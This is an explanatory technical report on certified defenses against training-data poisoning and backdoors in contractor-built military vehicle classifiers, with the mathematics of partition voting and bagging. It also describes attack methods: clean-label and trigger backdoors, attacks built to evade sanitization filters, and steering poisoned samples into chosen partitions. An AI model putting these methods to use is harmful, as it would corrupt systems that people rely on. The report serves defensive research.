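# Certified defenses against poisoned training data and backdoors in contractor-supplied military AI models

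## Poisoned training data, backdoors and what a certificate promises

A machine-learning classifier learns from labeled examples how to sort inputs into classes, so anyone who can change the examples can change how it sorts. Data poisoning means adding, removing or altering training samples so that the trained model misbehaves. A certified defense against data poisoning is a way of training a model so that it can supply a proof with its answer for a particular input. The proof shows that the answer would have been the same even if an attacker had tampered with up to a stated number of training samples. Most of these proofs date from 2020 or later, and researchers have tried them mainly on small public image collections.

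Poisoned data and backdoors are a military concern because armed forces now act on the output of AI models. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system, for tasks that include targeting in the Iran conflict. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that dependence on large amounts of data makes corrupting the data a plausible military strategy. When a contractor builds the model, many parties handle the data before the military receives anything.

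### From the camera to the delivered model

Suppose a prime contractor sells the military a classifier that sorts vehicles in overhead photographs into tanks, rocket launchers, trucks and cars. Several other firms do part of the work.

The contractor first collects photographs, licensing some from a commercial broker, downloading others from public collections and getting the rest from the military's own sensors. The broker can doctor what it sells, and a stranger can post pictures where the contractor will find them. The photographs then go to a labeling firm, whose annotators assign a class to each vehicle. An annotator usually cannot add photographs but can mislabel any they are given. Engineers then train the classifier, either at the contractor or at a company that rents out computing power. They can alter the data, the training code, the third-party libraries and the random numbers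 that the code uses. The military receives a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who handles that file can edit or replace it. Once the classifier is in use, an adversary in the field can still change the input by painting a vehicle or putting a panel on its roof.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by whether they control the training data, labels, model parameters, source code or inputs at the time of use, and whether they can query the model. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and Australian, British and New Zealand counterparts, for readers who include defense contractors. The agencies divide the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring, and list maliciously modified data as a risk in every stage from data collection onward. They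 also warn that bad material in one model can compromise later models that build on it. A contractor who starts from a public pretrained model therefore takes on this risk.

An attacker has the most opportunity during training. According to NIST, an attacker can plant hidden behavior through the source code, particularly where the owner outsources training. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer can deliver a model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one but misclassifies almost any input after a slight change that only the holder of a secret key knows how to make. Even proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm does not rule this out, because the trainer can manipulate the random numbers the algorithm uses.

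### Poisoning, flipped labels and backdoors

In the crudest form of poisoning, the broker adds junk photographs with arbitrary labels to its delivery, and the classifier gets worse at everything. Label flipping changes only the labels. For example, an annotator marks rocket launchers as trucks, and the classifier learns to do the same.

Clean-label poisoning alters training examples but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels would reveal no error. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto correctly labeled photographs of cats in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labeled pictures. Classifiers trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

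The hat is also an example of a backdoor, a learned behavior that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In the textbook case, the attacker adds a small red square to a few training pictures and labels them all "dog". The finished model recognizes a horse as a horse, but calls the same horse a dog once the square is in the picture. A backdoor has to leave performance on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged, so a backdoored model can pass a buyer's acceptance test on ordinary photographs. The attacker may not need many samples. Khaddaj and colleagues cite work in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough against datasets collected from across the web.

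### Why filters gave way to proofs

Inspecting training data and removing whatever looks wrong works well against attackers who have not planned for it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to evade such filters. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%, while the older attacks they tried, which took no account of defenses, failed against the same filters. They attribute this to coordination: anomaly detectors suit accidents, which happen independently of one another, but an attacker can choose all the poisoned samples to work together.

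Detectors designed for backdoors had the same problem. Many of them assume that poisoned and clean samples form separate clusters in the model's internal representation of the data. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, confirmed this for a range of known attacks, then built attacks that do not produce this separation. In the *BadCLIP++* (2026) experiments on models that learn from pictures and text together, one filter caught about 0.3% of the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones.

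Khaddaj and colleagues think the difficulty is one of principle. In ImageNet as it stands, with no tampering at all, an attacker can push a classifier toward the answer "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to the picture. Deer antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Nobody planted these triggers. They are features of the data, and so is a planted trigger, which means that no detector can tell the two apart without assuming something about the data or the attack. An attacker who learns the assumption can try to violate it. (Their own detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and they state this openly.)

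Published tests of backdoor defenses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and works around it. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the reviewers ran a sample of defenses on ImageNet, only one blocked the backdoor and kept the model accurate.

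Better testing would help, but it could not rule out every attack. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) observe in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is close to limitless. A defense that stops every known attack may therefore still fail against the next one. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, present certified defenses as the way to end this cycle of new attacks and new defenses, since a proof can also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet.

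### The form of a certificate

Write *D* for the training set in hand, *x* for an input, and *h*(*D*, *x*) for the class that the model assigns to *x* after training on *D*. A certificate of size *r* for *x* is a proof that

*h*(*D*′, *x*) = *h*(*D*, *x*) for every training set *D*′ within distance *r* of *D*.

Here, the distance between two training sets is the number of samples in which they differ. The certified poisoning size of *x* is the largest *r* for which the proof holds, and it varies between inputs. The sets *D*′ include sets with clean-label poison, sets that would pass any filter, and sets that an attacker chose with full knowledge of the defense. The main methods obtain such proofs by training many models on different parts of the data and letting them vote, so that a few poisoned samples can change only a few votes.

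The certificate still applies when a buyer has only the delivered data and not the clean data, because the distance between the two sets is the same in both directions. Suppose the delivered set contains five poisoned insertions, and the model trained on it has a certified poisoning size of nine for some photograph. The clean set is at distance five from the delivered one, so it is among the sets *D*′, and a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer for that photograph.

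None of this requires the data to follow a particular distribution, but good accuracy depends on how often useful features appear in the data. If no twelve samples can change the model's answer for a photograph, then twelve genuine pictures of a new launcher cannot change it either. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced DPA, the standard voting method. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that many useful features occur in only a few samples, so DPA can certify predictions against only a limited number of poisoned samples while keeping competitive accuracy.

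A certificate also holds only within its threat model, the statement of what the attacker may change and by how much. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, define the threat model by four limits: the number of training samples the attacker may alter, the change to each sample's content, the change to its label, and the change to the input at the time of use. The basic voting methods limit the number of altered samples, leave their content and labels unrestricted, and allow no change to the input. A certificate for a clean photograph of a launcher therefore does not cover a photograph of the same launcher with a trigger painted on it. The second photograph needs its own certificate or a method that allows for changes to the input.

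Steinhardt and colleagues used "certified" for a different guarantee, an approximate upper bound on the model's average loss against any attacker who adds up to a given fraction of poisoned data. The bound applies to a defender who removes outliers before training. It assumes that the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error, and that removing outliers has little effect on the clean data. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they certified an error of at most 7% with 30% poisoned data, provided the filter used the true center of each class. When the filter estimated the centers from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%.

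Even where it holds, a ceiling on average error does not protect any particular input. A vehicle classifier could meet a 7% ceiling and still misclassify every rocket launcher, as long as launchers made up less than 7% of the photographs. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, Rosenfeld (2020) contrasts this with certificates for single inputs, which rule out a change in one specific answer but do not guarantee that the answer is correct: "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." For example, a program that answered "truck" to every photograph, whatever its training data, would have certificates of unlimited size, even for photographs of other vehicles.

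Buyers can also confuse a certified defense with a supplier's certification. The NSA and its partners recommend that buyers consider requiring dataset and model providers to formally certify that their products are free of known compromised data. This assurance from the supplier proves nothing about how a model would answer.

### Counting poisoned samples

Papers on certified defenses do not all measure *r* in the same unit. Levine and Feizi count the samples that appear in one training set but not the other. An insertion or a deletion counts as one, and an altered sample counts as two because the old version is deleted and a new one inserted. Jia and colleagues, who work with bagging (voting among models trained on random subsamples), count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and alterations that turns one set into the other, so an altered sample counts as one. If the second set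 lacks *a* of the first set's samples and contains *b* new ones, the distance is *a* + *b* by Levine and Feizi's count and the larger of *a* and *b* by Jia and colleagues' count.

| Tampering | Cost in the DPA count | Cost in the bagging count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 photographs inserted | 10 | 10 |
| 10 photographs deleted | 10 | 10 |
| 10 photographs altered or relabeled | 20 | 10 |
| 5 photographs deleted, 5 others inserted | 10 | 5 |

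A DPA certificate of size nine therefore covers nine insertions but only four relabeled photographs. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attackers who can only change labels, in which each flipped label counts as one change. Two certified sizes are directly comparable only if they use the same unit.

Each certified size applies to one input, so researchers summarize the sizes over a test set. Certified accuracy at *r* is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified poisoning size is at least *r*. At *r* = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, apart from any inputs on which the method declines to answer, and it never rises as *r* grows. The median certified size is the *r* at which certified accuracy is 50%. If a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 test photographs right, and exactly 500 of those have a certified size of nine or more, its certified accuracy at nine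 is 50% and its median certified size is nine. A classifier that gets fewer than half of the photographs right has no median certified size.

Certified accuracy can understate how well a model would perform under a real attack. Levine and Feizi let the attacker use the full poisoning budget separately against each test input, whereas a real attacker has to poison one training set that is used for every input. Certified accuracy can also overstate performance, because it depends on the test labels being correct. Abad and colleagues note that the literature routinely assumes the defender has a trusted set of clean samples. The buyer does not have one if the firm that labeled the training photographs also labeled the test photographs.

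The value of a certificate to a military buyer depends on how large *r* can get before the classifier becomes too inaccurate to use, and on whether a supplier's tampering falls within that *r*. A stranger who adds a few photographs to a public collection might well stay within *r*, but a labeling firm handles every label in the set and could exceed it. If a trainer plants a backdoor through the code, the certificate does not apply even when the training set is unchanged, at distance zero, because the delivered model did not come from the training procedure *h* that the proof describes.

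## Majority vote over separate partitions of the data

In an ordinary classifier, every training photograph can influence every weight, so it is very hard to prove how much damage one bad photograph can do. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), Levine and Feizi's voting method, limits that influence by using each photograph to train only one of the voting models. One bad photograph can therefore change at most one vote, which is why the certificate can be calculated by counting votes.

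### From photographs to votes

The engineer first chooses *k*, the number of partitions, and then works through four steps.

1. Hash each sample. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns a sample into a whole number. Levine and Feizi add up the values of all the pixels in the image.
2. Assign the sample to a partition. Divide the number by *k* and keep the remainder. With 50 partitions, a photograph whose pixels add up to 1,204,317 goes into partition 17.
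3. Train one base model on each partition, with the same procedure every time but only that partition's samples.
4. To classify a new input, run all *k* base models on it and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed numbering wins.

Each base model learns from about 1/*k* of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. The vote recovers part of the lost accuracy because the base models make partly different mistakes. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 partitions, Levine and Feizi's base models averaged 56% accuracy and the vote reached 70%.

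Training 50 base models takes far less than 50 times the work of training one, since each trains on only a fiftieth of the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, saved more time by making the networks narrower as their number grew. On a reduced-resolution ImageNet, 16 base models took 2.9 hours to train, against 5.3 hours for a single full-width network. Classifying the 50,000 test pictures, however, took roughly six to eight times as long as with the single network, because every input has to pass through all 16 models. The vote was also much less accurate than the single network.

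### Why a few samples cannot change the answer

If DPA runs on two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ by *r* insertions and deletions, a photograph in both sets lands in the same partition both times, because the hash depends only on the photograph. A partition can differ between the two runs only if it contains one of the *r* photographs that belong to just one set. At most *r* partitions therefore differ, and fewer do if some of those photographs land in the same partition.

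Wherever a partition is the same in both runs, training produces the same base model, which casts the same vote on the input *x*. So at most *r* votes differ. A changed vote does the most harm when it moves from the winning class straight to a rival, because the winner loses one vote and the rival gains one. The vote margin narrows by two. After *r* changed votes it has narrowed by at most 2*r*, and the winner keeps its place as long as some margin is left, or if the margin is exactly zero and the winner comes first in the numbering. Solving for *r* gives the certified poisoning size:

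*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2⌋

Here *n*₁ is the number of votes for the winner and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. The correction *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not, and the brackets mean rounding down. (If two rivals have equal votes, the one that wins ties against the winner counts as the runner-up.)

Suppose the vehicle classifier numbers its classes in the order tank, rocket launcher, truck, car. Fifty base models classify one photograph, and "rocket launcher" gets 36 votes, "tank" 9, "truck" 5 and "car" none. "Tank" would win a tie with "rocket launcher" because it comes first in the order. The formula gives (36 − 9 − 1) / 2 = 13. If 13 poisoned photographs each move a vote from "rocket launcher" to "tank", the count becomes 23 to 22 and the answer is still "rocket launcher". A fourteenth could make the count 22 to 23 and change the answer to "tank".

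The certificate covers 13 insertions or deletions. Altering a photograph counts as one deletion and one insertion, and the old and new versions may belong in different partitions, so each alteration can change two votes. The certificate therefore covers only 6 altered photographs, because six can change up to 12 votes and a seventh could bring the total to 14.

The size of the certificate depends on the strongest rival label. An attacker who wants this launcher classified specifically as a truck must change more votes, at least 16, because "truck" starts with 5 votes and loses ties to "rocket launcher".

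### The ceiling at half the number of partitions

The margin is largest, at *k*, when all the base models agree, so no DPA certificate can exceed *k*/2. With 50 partitions, the limit is 25 insertions or deletions, regardless of the size of the training set.

Certifying against more poisoned samples takes more partitions. With a fixed amount of data, increasing the number of partitions *k* makes each one smaller and the base models worse, until they disagree so often that the margin shrinks faster than *k* grows. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) gives an example of this problem when data are scarce, using models that classify the points of a network from the links between them. To guard against tampering with both labels and links, the method could use only about 10 partitions, and almost no usable certified accuracy remained against even one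 poisoned label or link.

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) worked out how the number of partitions should grow with the dataset. For *m* samples, of which an attacker can replace *b*, the simplest version of their method uses √(*b* × *m*) partitions. With a million samples and *b* = 100, that means 10,000 partitions of 100 samples each, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the base models. They prove that, with enough data, this kind of voting can bring certified accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%, provided that the problem is learnable without an attacker and *b* grows more slowly than *m*.

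More data may not help if the attacker controls a fixed share of it. Gao and colleagues construct a simple problem with two classes separated by a flat boundary. In this problem, an attacker who can flip any fixed fraction of the labels, however small, can get nearly any chosen input misclassified, whatever the learning method. The attacker flips the labels of samples around the target and directly opposite it, so the result looks just like an honest dataset with a flat boundary at a different angle. This is a worst case, and models trained on real photographs may be harder to attack. But the threat from a labeling firm that handles every label is better described as a share of the data than as a fixed number of samples.

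The ceiling limits what DPA can prove, but the method may resist larger attacks in practice. The proof assumes that one poisoned sample is always enough to change a base model's vote, which is often untrue. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) obtain larger certificates by calculating how many flipped labels each base model can withstand. Other refinements let the partitions overlap (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*) or add a second round of voting (*Run-Off Election*, 2023).

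Wang and Feizi tested DPA against more poisoned pictures than its certificates cover. They put a black square on a few of the 1.28 million training pictures, labeled them all as one class, and counted how often the square then turned test pictures into that class. With 32 poisoned pictures, the attack worked 70% of the time on a single network and 23% of the time on DPA with 16 partitions, which can certify against at most 8 poisoned pictures. They attribute the difference to the tendency of a base model with only two or three poisoned pictures to memorize them without learning the trigger. With 128 poisoned pictures, the rates were 95% and 84%, so DPA added little protection.

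### What the training procedure has to respect

The proof fails if a sample's partition depends on anything besides the sample itself. Suppose an engineer puts the first thousand photographs of a delivery into partition 1, the next thousand into partition 2, and so on. An attacker who inserts one photograph at the start pushes the last photograph of every partition into the next one, which changes every base model. Levine and Feizi therefore require a hash that does not depend on the number, content or order of the other samples. Splitting by position is safe only against an attacker who can replace samples but cannot insert, delete or reorder them, a case that Gao and colleagues treat separately.

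Web collections often contain many copies of the same picture. A plain hash sends all the copies to one partition. The proof still holds, but the partitions can end up very uneven in size. To spread the copies out, Gao and colleagues hash each one together with a count of the copies before it. Because the copies are identical, adding another changes only one partition.

Training also has to be deterministic, so that the same partition always yields the same base model. Neural networks normally start from random weights and process their samples in random order, so a second run on identical data can produce a model that votes differently even without poisoning. Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each partition by pixel values and label before training, and they fix the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. Each partition gets its own seed. When all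 the base models used one seed, they tended to make the same mistakes, and in one experiment on MNIST the vote's accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

Wang and colleagues call determinism "hardly an issue", since engineers can make practically any classification algorithm deterministic. The random seeds also do not have to be secret. In the standard attack that Gao and colleagues define, the attacker knows the learner's random choices before tampering with the data.

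An easier mistake is to let the partitions share something computed from all the training data. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values using the mean and spread of the training pictures. Levine and Feizi found that the published code they were building on calculated these normalization constants from the whole training set, even when it trained on a small part of it. Inserting one very bright photograph would shift the constants and therefore change the input to every base model. Levine and Feizi fixed this by calculating the constants separately for each partition. Running an outlier filter over the whole dataset before the split would break the proof in the same way, as would giving all the base models image features learned from all the photographs.

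A buyer could not detect any of these mistakes by testing the classifier, because a flawed classifier would be about as accurate as a correct one. The same formula would still produce certificates from its votes, but they would be worthless.

### Can an attacker aim at one partition?

The pixel-sum hash is easy to manipulate. Brightening a single pixel by one step raises the sum by one and moves the photograph to the next partition, so an attacker who knows *k* can choose which partition each poisoned photograph goes into.

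Choosing the partitions gains the attacker nothing up to the certified size, because the proof already allows for the poisoned samples falling in the worst possible partitions. Beyond that size, it can help a great deal. Suppose an attacker targets the launcher photograph, with its 36, 9 and 5 votes, using 14 poisoned photographs that can each turn any base model to "tank". An attacker who can choose the partitions puts each photograph into a different one whose base model voted "rocket launcher", and "tank" wins. If the photographs land at random, the attack succeeds only about once in 450 tries, because some usually share a partition or land in partitions whose base models already vote "tank".

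Wang and Feizi complain that using the pixel sum as the hash has led researchers to assume, wrongly, that attackers can easily target a particular base model. The assumption seems right for the pixel sum but would be wrong for DPA in general, since the theorem allows any hash that depends only on the sample, and Wang and Feizi propose a better one.

To compute Wang and Feizi's hash, the engineer draws a random weight for each pixel from the whole numbers below a large prime *p*. The hash value is the remainder when the weighted sum of the pixel values is divided by *p*. If two photographs differ in a pixel, then whatever the other weights are, only one of the *p* possible weights for that pixel gives both photographs the same hash value, so the chance of a collision is 1 in *p*. Wang and Feizi used the first prime above 2⁴⁸ and two independent sets of weights, which made the chance of any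 collision among their 1.28 million pictures about 10⁻¹⁷. Sorting is also faster, because the computer compares hash values instead of comparing pictures pixel by pixel.

People who do not know the weights cannot tell which partition a photograph will go to. Anyone who knows them can make slightly different versions of a photograph until one goes to the partition they want, which takes about *k* attempts. The engineer therefore has to keep the weights secret from everyone who supplies data. If the engineer is the attacker, the new hash adds no protection.

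### Certificates computed on data that may be poisoned

A buyer who has only the delivered data can still rely on a certificate, because the distance between two training sets is the same in both directions. Levine and Feizi state their theorem for a clean training set and any poisoned version of it, but their proof does not depend on which set is clean. Wang and colleagues state the theorem for any second training set.

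If the base models trained on the delivered photographs cast 36 votes for "rocket launcher" and 9 and 5 for two other answers, any clean set that differs from the delivery by at most 13 insertions and deletions in total would also have produced "rocket launcher". Both the photographs that the broker withheld and those that the broker added count toward the 13.

The size of the certificate depends on which set the buyer computes it from. The table shows how the votes on the launcher photograph change when an attacker inserts poisoned photographs that each move one vote from "rocket launcher" to "tank".

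| Poisoned photographs inserted | Votes for launcher, tank, truck | Answer | Certified size on the delivered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36, 9, 5 | rocket launcher | 13 |
| 10 | 26, 19, 5 | rocket launcher | 3 |
| 20 | 16, 29, 5 | tank | 6 |

With 20 insertions, the buyer gets a wrong answer with a certificate of 6. The certificate is valid because it covers only training sets within 6 insertions or deletions of the poisoned set, and the clean set is 20 away. Whenever poisoning changes an answer, the new answer's certificate is smaller than the number of insertions and deletions the attacker made. Otherwise the certificate would cover the clean set, and training on the clean set would have given the same answer.

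A buyer who is confident that a supplier inserted or deleted at most ten photographs can accept every answer with a certified size of ten or more, because poisoning cannot have changed those answers, and send the rest to a human analyst. The attacker can still add to the analyst's workload by lowering certificates. With ten insertions, the answer in the table is still "rocket launcher", but its certificate drops from 13 to 3, so the buyer can no longer accept it. Levine and Feizi computed their published certificates on untampered datasets, so a buyer with a poisoned delivery may see smaller ones.

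*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) also starts from a training set that may already be corrupted, but it seeks a guarantee that the answer is correct, not just unchanged. The method works with a class of candidate rules fixed in advance, such as all straight lines that could separate two kinds of points. It keeps every rule that misclassifies no more than a stated share of the delivered data, and it answers with confidence only where all those rules agree. If the true rule belongs to the class and the attacker corrupted no more than the stated share, the true rule is among those kept, so the answer must be right.

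Balcan and colleagues have an efficient algorithm for straight-line boundaries when the data follow certain well-behaved distributions. The idea seems hard for a buyer to apply to overhead photographs. A class broad enough to contain a perfect vehicle classifier would probably also contain many rules that fit the data equally well but disagree about almost every new photograph. A DPA certificate does not assume that the class contains a perfect classifier, but the answer it protects may be wrong.

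### Trusting the images and doubting only the labels

A photograph's pixel sum doesn't depend on its label, so a relabeled photograph stays in its partition and can change only one vote. If an attacker can only flip labels, a result of 36, 9 and 5 votes is therefore certified against 13 flips, compared with only 6 altered photographs under the general count.

Levine and Feizi extend this with a second method, Semi-Supervised DPA (SS-DPA). If the attacker cannot tamper with the images, every base model can safely learn from all of them, provided it uses only the labels from its own partition. This is semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on many unlabeled samples and a few labeled ones. The certificate uses the same formula as before, but *r* now counts flipped labels.

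To avoid processing the full image collection *k* times, Levine and Feizi first train one network on all the images without labels. For MNIST, the network learns to recognize how far an image has been rotated. For CIFAR-10, it learns to match differently altered versions of the same image. Both tasks produce general visual features, so each base model needs only a little further training to attach labels to them. Sharing features would void the certificate in plain DPA, but it is safe here because the features are learned without labels, so flipping labels cannot change them.

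With 250 partitions of CIFAR-10, each base model has about 200 labeled pictures, and the shared features raise the base models' average accuracy from 35% under DPA to 86% under SS-DPA. The engineer can then use many more partitions before the vote becomes too inaccurate, so the certificates against label flipping are much larger than those against general poisoning.

SS-DPA also replaces the hash. The engineer sorts all the images by their pixel values and deals them out to the partitions in turn, like cards, so the partitions come out almost exactly equal in size. Equal sizes help because a base model loses more from having too few samples than it gains from having extra ones. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions of about 20 pictures each, sorting raised the average accuracy of the base models from 55% to 58%. (Levine and Feizi's theorem assumes that no image appears twice with different labels,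 and their code checks for this.)

In an extreme case, a base model needs only one label. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s, Levine and Feizi first sorted the 13,007 training images into two clusters by appearance alone. Each base model then received one labeled image and assigned that label to the image's cluster and the other label to the other cluster. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and all of those answers would have stayed the same even if 5,952 labels, nearly 46% of the total, had been flipped. The clustering had already separated most of the 1s from the 7s, so the labels were needed only to decide which cluster was which.

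An SS-DPA certificate holds only if the images are exactly what they would have been without an attacker. A single inserted photograph can change the shared features, and it moves every image after it in the sorted order to a different partition. The certificate therefore covers tampering by the labeling firm's annotators but not by the broker who sold the photographs.

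## Majority vote over random subsamples (bagging)

DPA limits the influence of a poisoned photograph by using it to train only one base model. Bagging achieves a similar effect by chance. For each base model, the engineer draws *k* photographs at random from the *n* in the training set, with replacement, so the same photograph can be drawn more than once. (In this section, *k* is the size of a subsample, not the number of partitions.) When *k* is much smaller than *n* and poisoned photographs are rare, most subsamples contain none of them.

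Statisticians developed bagging to make unstable models more accurate. Biggio and colleagues suggested it as a defense against poisoning in 2011 but gave no proof. Jia and colleagues supplied a proof that holds for any training algorithm, even one that produces a different model each time it runs.

### How the proof works

Suppose the contractor has 50,000 vehicle photographs and trains each base model on 500 of them, drawn at random with replacement. If an attacker alters 28 photographs, a subsample contains none of them with probability (1 − 28/50,000)⁵⁰⁰, or 75.6%. The other 24.4% of subsamples contain at least one.

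The proof concerns an ideal ensemble with one base model for every possible subsample. The label probability of a class is the share of these models that choose it, and the ensemble returns the class with the highest label probability. For example, on clean data "rocket launcher" might have a label probability of 70% and "tank" 20%, a gap of 50 percentage points.

A subsample that contains none of the 28 altered photographs, in either version, is equally likely to be drawn from the clean set and the altered set. Training on it gives the same result either way, so the attacker has no influence there. Subsamples with an original version of one of the 28 can come only from the clean set, and those with an altered version can come only from the altered set.

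To find the worst case, Jia and colleagues use the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about deciding which of two random sources produced an observation. Under the lemma, the best rule ranks observations by how much more likely they are under one source than under the other. Here the sources are the clean and altered training sets, and the observations are subsamples. "Rocket launcher" therefore does worst when as many of its votes as possible come from subsamples that only the clean set can produce. It then loses all 24.4 percentage points and falls to 45.6%. "Tank" does best when it keeps its 20% and also wins every subsample that contains an altered photograph. That takes it to 44.4%, so "rocket launcher" still wins. With 29 altered photographs, the figures would be 44.8% and 45.2%, and "tank" could win.

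Rose and Oprea, who also combine bagging with random noise to certify against triggers, reduce the result to one condition: the gap must be more than twice the chance that a subsample contains an altered sample. The factor of two has the same origin as in DPA, since a changed vote can leave the winner and go straight to a rival. Solving the condition for *r* gives the certified poisoning size for altered samples:

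*r* = ⌈*n* × (1 − ᵏ√(1 − *g*/2)) − 1⌉

Here *g* is the gap between the two highest label probabilities, ᵏ√ is the *k*-th root, and the brackets mean rounding up. A tie is not enough, so *r* must be strictly below *n* × (1 − ᵏ√(1 − *g*/2)). Subtracting 1 and then rounding up gives the largest such whole number. For *n* = 50,000, *k* = 500 and *g* = 0.5, the product is 28.8, so *r* is 28. If every base model agreed, *g* would be 1 and *r* would be 69, the maximum for any photograph with subsamples of this size.

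The certificate of 28 also covers any mixture of alterations, insertions and deletions that Jia and colleagues would count as 28 changes. With the same gap of 0.5, the answer would survive 40 changes if the attacker could only insert photographs, or 69 if the attacker could only delete them. Altering a photograph does the damage of both a deletion, which takes votes from the winner without giving them to a rival, and an insertion, which gives a rival new votes but leaves the old ones in proportion.

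DPA with 100 partitions would also train each base model on about 500 photographs. If the winning class led by 50 of the 100 votes, DPA's certificate would cover 25 insertions or deletions, or 12 alterations. Bagging's certificate is larger, but establishing the vote gap it depends on requires many more than 100 models.

### What the tightness theorem leaves open

Jia and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight: nobody who knows only *n*, *k* and the label probabilities can prove a larger one. For any larger number of poisoned samples, they construct a training algorithm and a poisoned dataset that fit the same probabilities but make the winner lose or tie. (The theorem sets aside tiny rounding errors and some unusual combinations of probabilities.)

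Altering 29 photographs might not change the answer of a real classifier, because the constructed algorithm is artificial. It returns "tank" whenever a subsample contains an altered photograph, whereas a neural network trained on 499 genuine photographs and one altered one would probably answer as it did before. An engineer who knows how the base models respond to poison may therefore be able to prove a stronger guarantee, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues do for flipped labels. Rose and Oprea's proof of tightness also requires all the samples to be distinct. If the dataset contains duplicates, the certificate is still valid but may be smaller than it needs to be.

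### Choosing the size of the subsamples

Larger subsamples are more likely to contain poisoned data, so the certificate shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to *k*. The table gives the formula's results for 50,000 photographs with a gap of 0.5.

| Photographs per subsample (*k*) | Altered photographs certified (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 286 |
| 100 | 143 |
| 500 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
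| 50,000 | 0 |

The bottom row shows bagging as statisticians normally use it, with subsamples as large as the dataset. A single altered photograph then appears in 63% of the subsamples, so even a unanimous vote cannot be certified against it.

The top rows are too optimistic, because the gap would not stay at 0.5. A base model that has seen only 50 photographs makes more mistakes, and the votes scatter. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, larger subsamples gave higher accuracy on clean data, but certified accuracy then fell faster as the number of poisoned samples rose. Their default was 30 pictures per subsample for MNIST, where digits are easy to learn, and 500 for CIFAR-10. (With 100 per subsample, they certified 91.1% accuracy on MNIST against 100 poisoned pictures.)

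Subsamples can be smaller if each base model starts from a network that already recognizes general visual features. Jia and colleagues took features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained each CIFAR-10 base model on only 100 images, which raised certified accuracy considerably. They assumed the pretrained network was clean. If its supplier had poisoned it, all the base models would share the poisoned features, and the certificate would not cover the damage.

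### Estimating the vote

No one can train the ideal ensemble, because the number of possible subsamples of 500 photographs from 50,000 has about 2,350 digits. Jia and colleagues instead train *N* base models, usually 1,000, each on its own random subsample, and treat their votes as a random sample of the ideal ensemble's votes.

The Clopper-Pearson method (1934) converts each label's vote count into lower and upper bounds on that label's probability. The certificate uses the lower bound for the winner and the upper bound for the runner-up, so the gap in the formula is smaller than the gap in vote shares. If the winner's lower bound is not above the runner-up's upper bound, the certification method returns no answer.

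Any of these bounds could be wrong if the engineer happens to draw unrepresentative subsamples. Jia and colleagues allow a total failure probability of 0.001 and divide it among all the classes and test inputs. With four vehicle classes and 10,000 test photographs, each bound has at most a 1 in 40 million chance of failing, so there is at least a 99.9% chance that every certificate issued for the photographs is valid. The engineer can use the same 1,000 models for all 10,000 photographs.

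This caution lowers the certificate only slightly when there are enough models. If all the base models vote "rocket launcher", the ideal certificate is 69, while the method gives 41 with 100 models, 65 with 1,000 and 68 with 10,000. Cutting the failure probability to 0.0001 would leave the certificate from 1,000 models at 65. But with only 20 models, two classes and 10,000 test inputs, even a unanimous vote gives the winner a lower bound of just 43%, so the method never returns an answer.

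The 99.9% is a probability over the random draw of subsamples. It holds only if the supplier finalized the data before the engineer drew the subsamples, and the engineer kept the first draw instead of redrawing until the certificates looked better.

DPA needs neither assumption. Levine and Feizi describe its certificates as exact and deterministic. The vote includes every base model, so nothing has to be estimated, and anyone who repeats the training gets the same certificate. However, DPA requires deterministic training, whereas bagging allows random training as one more source of variation in the votes.

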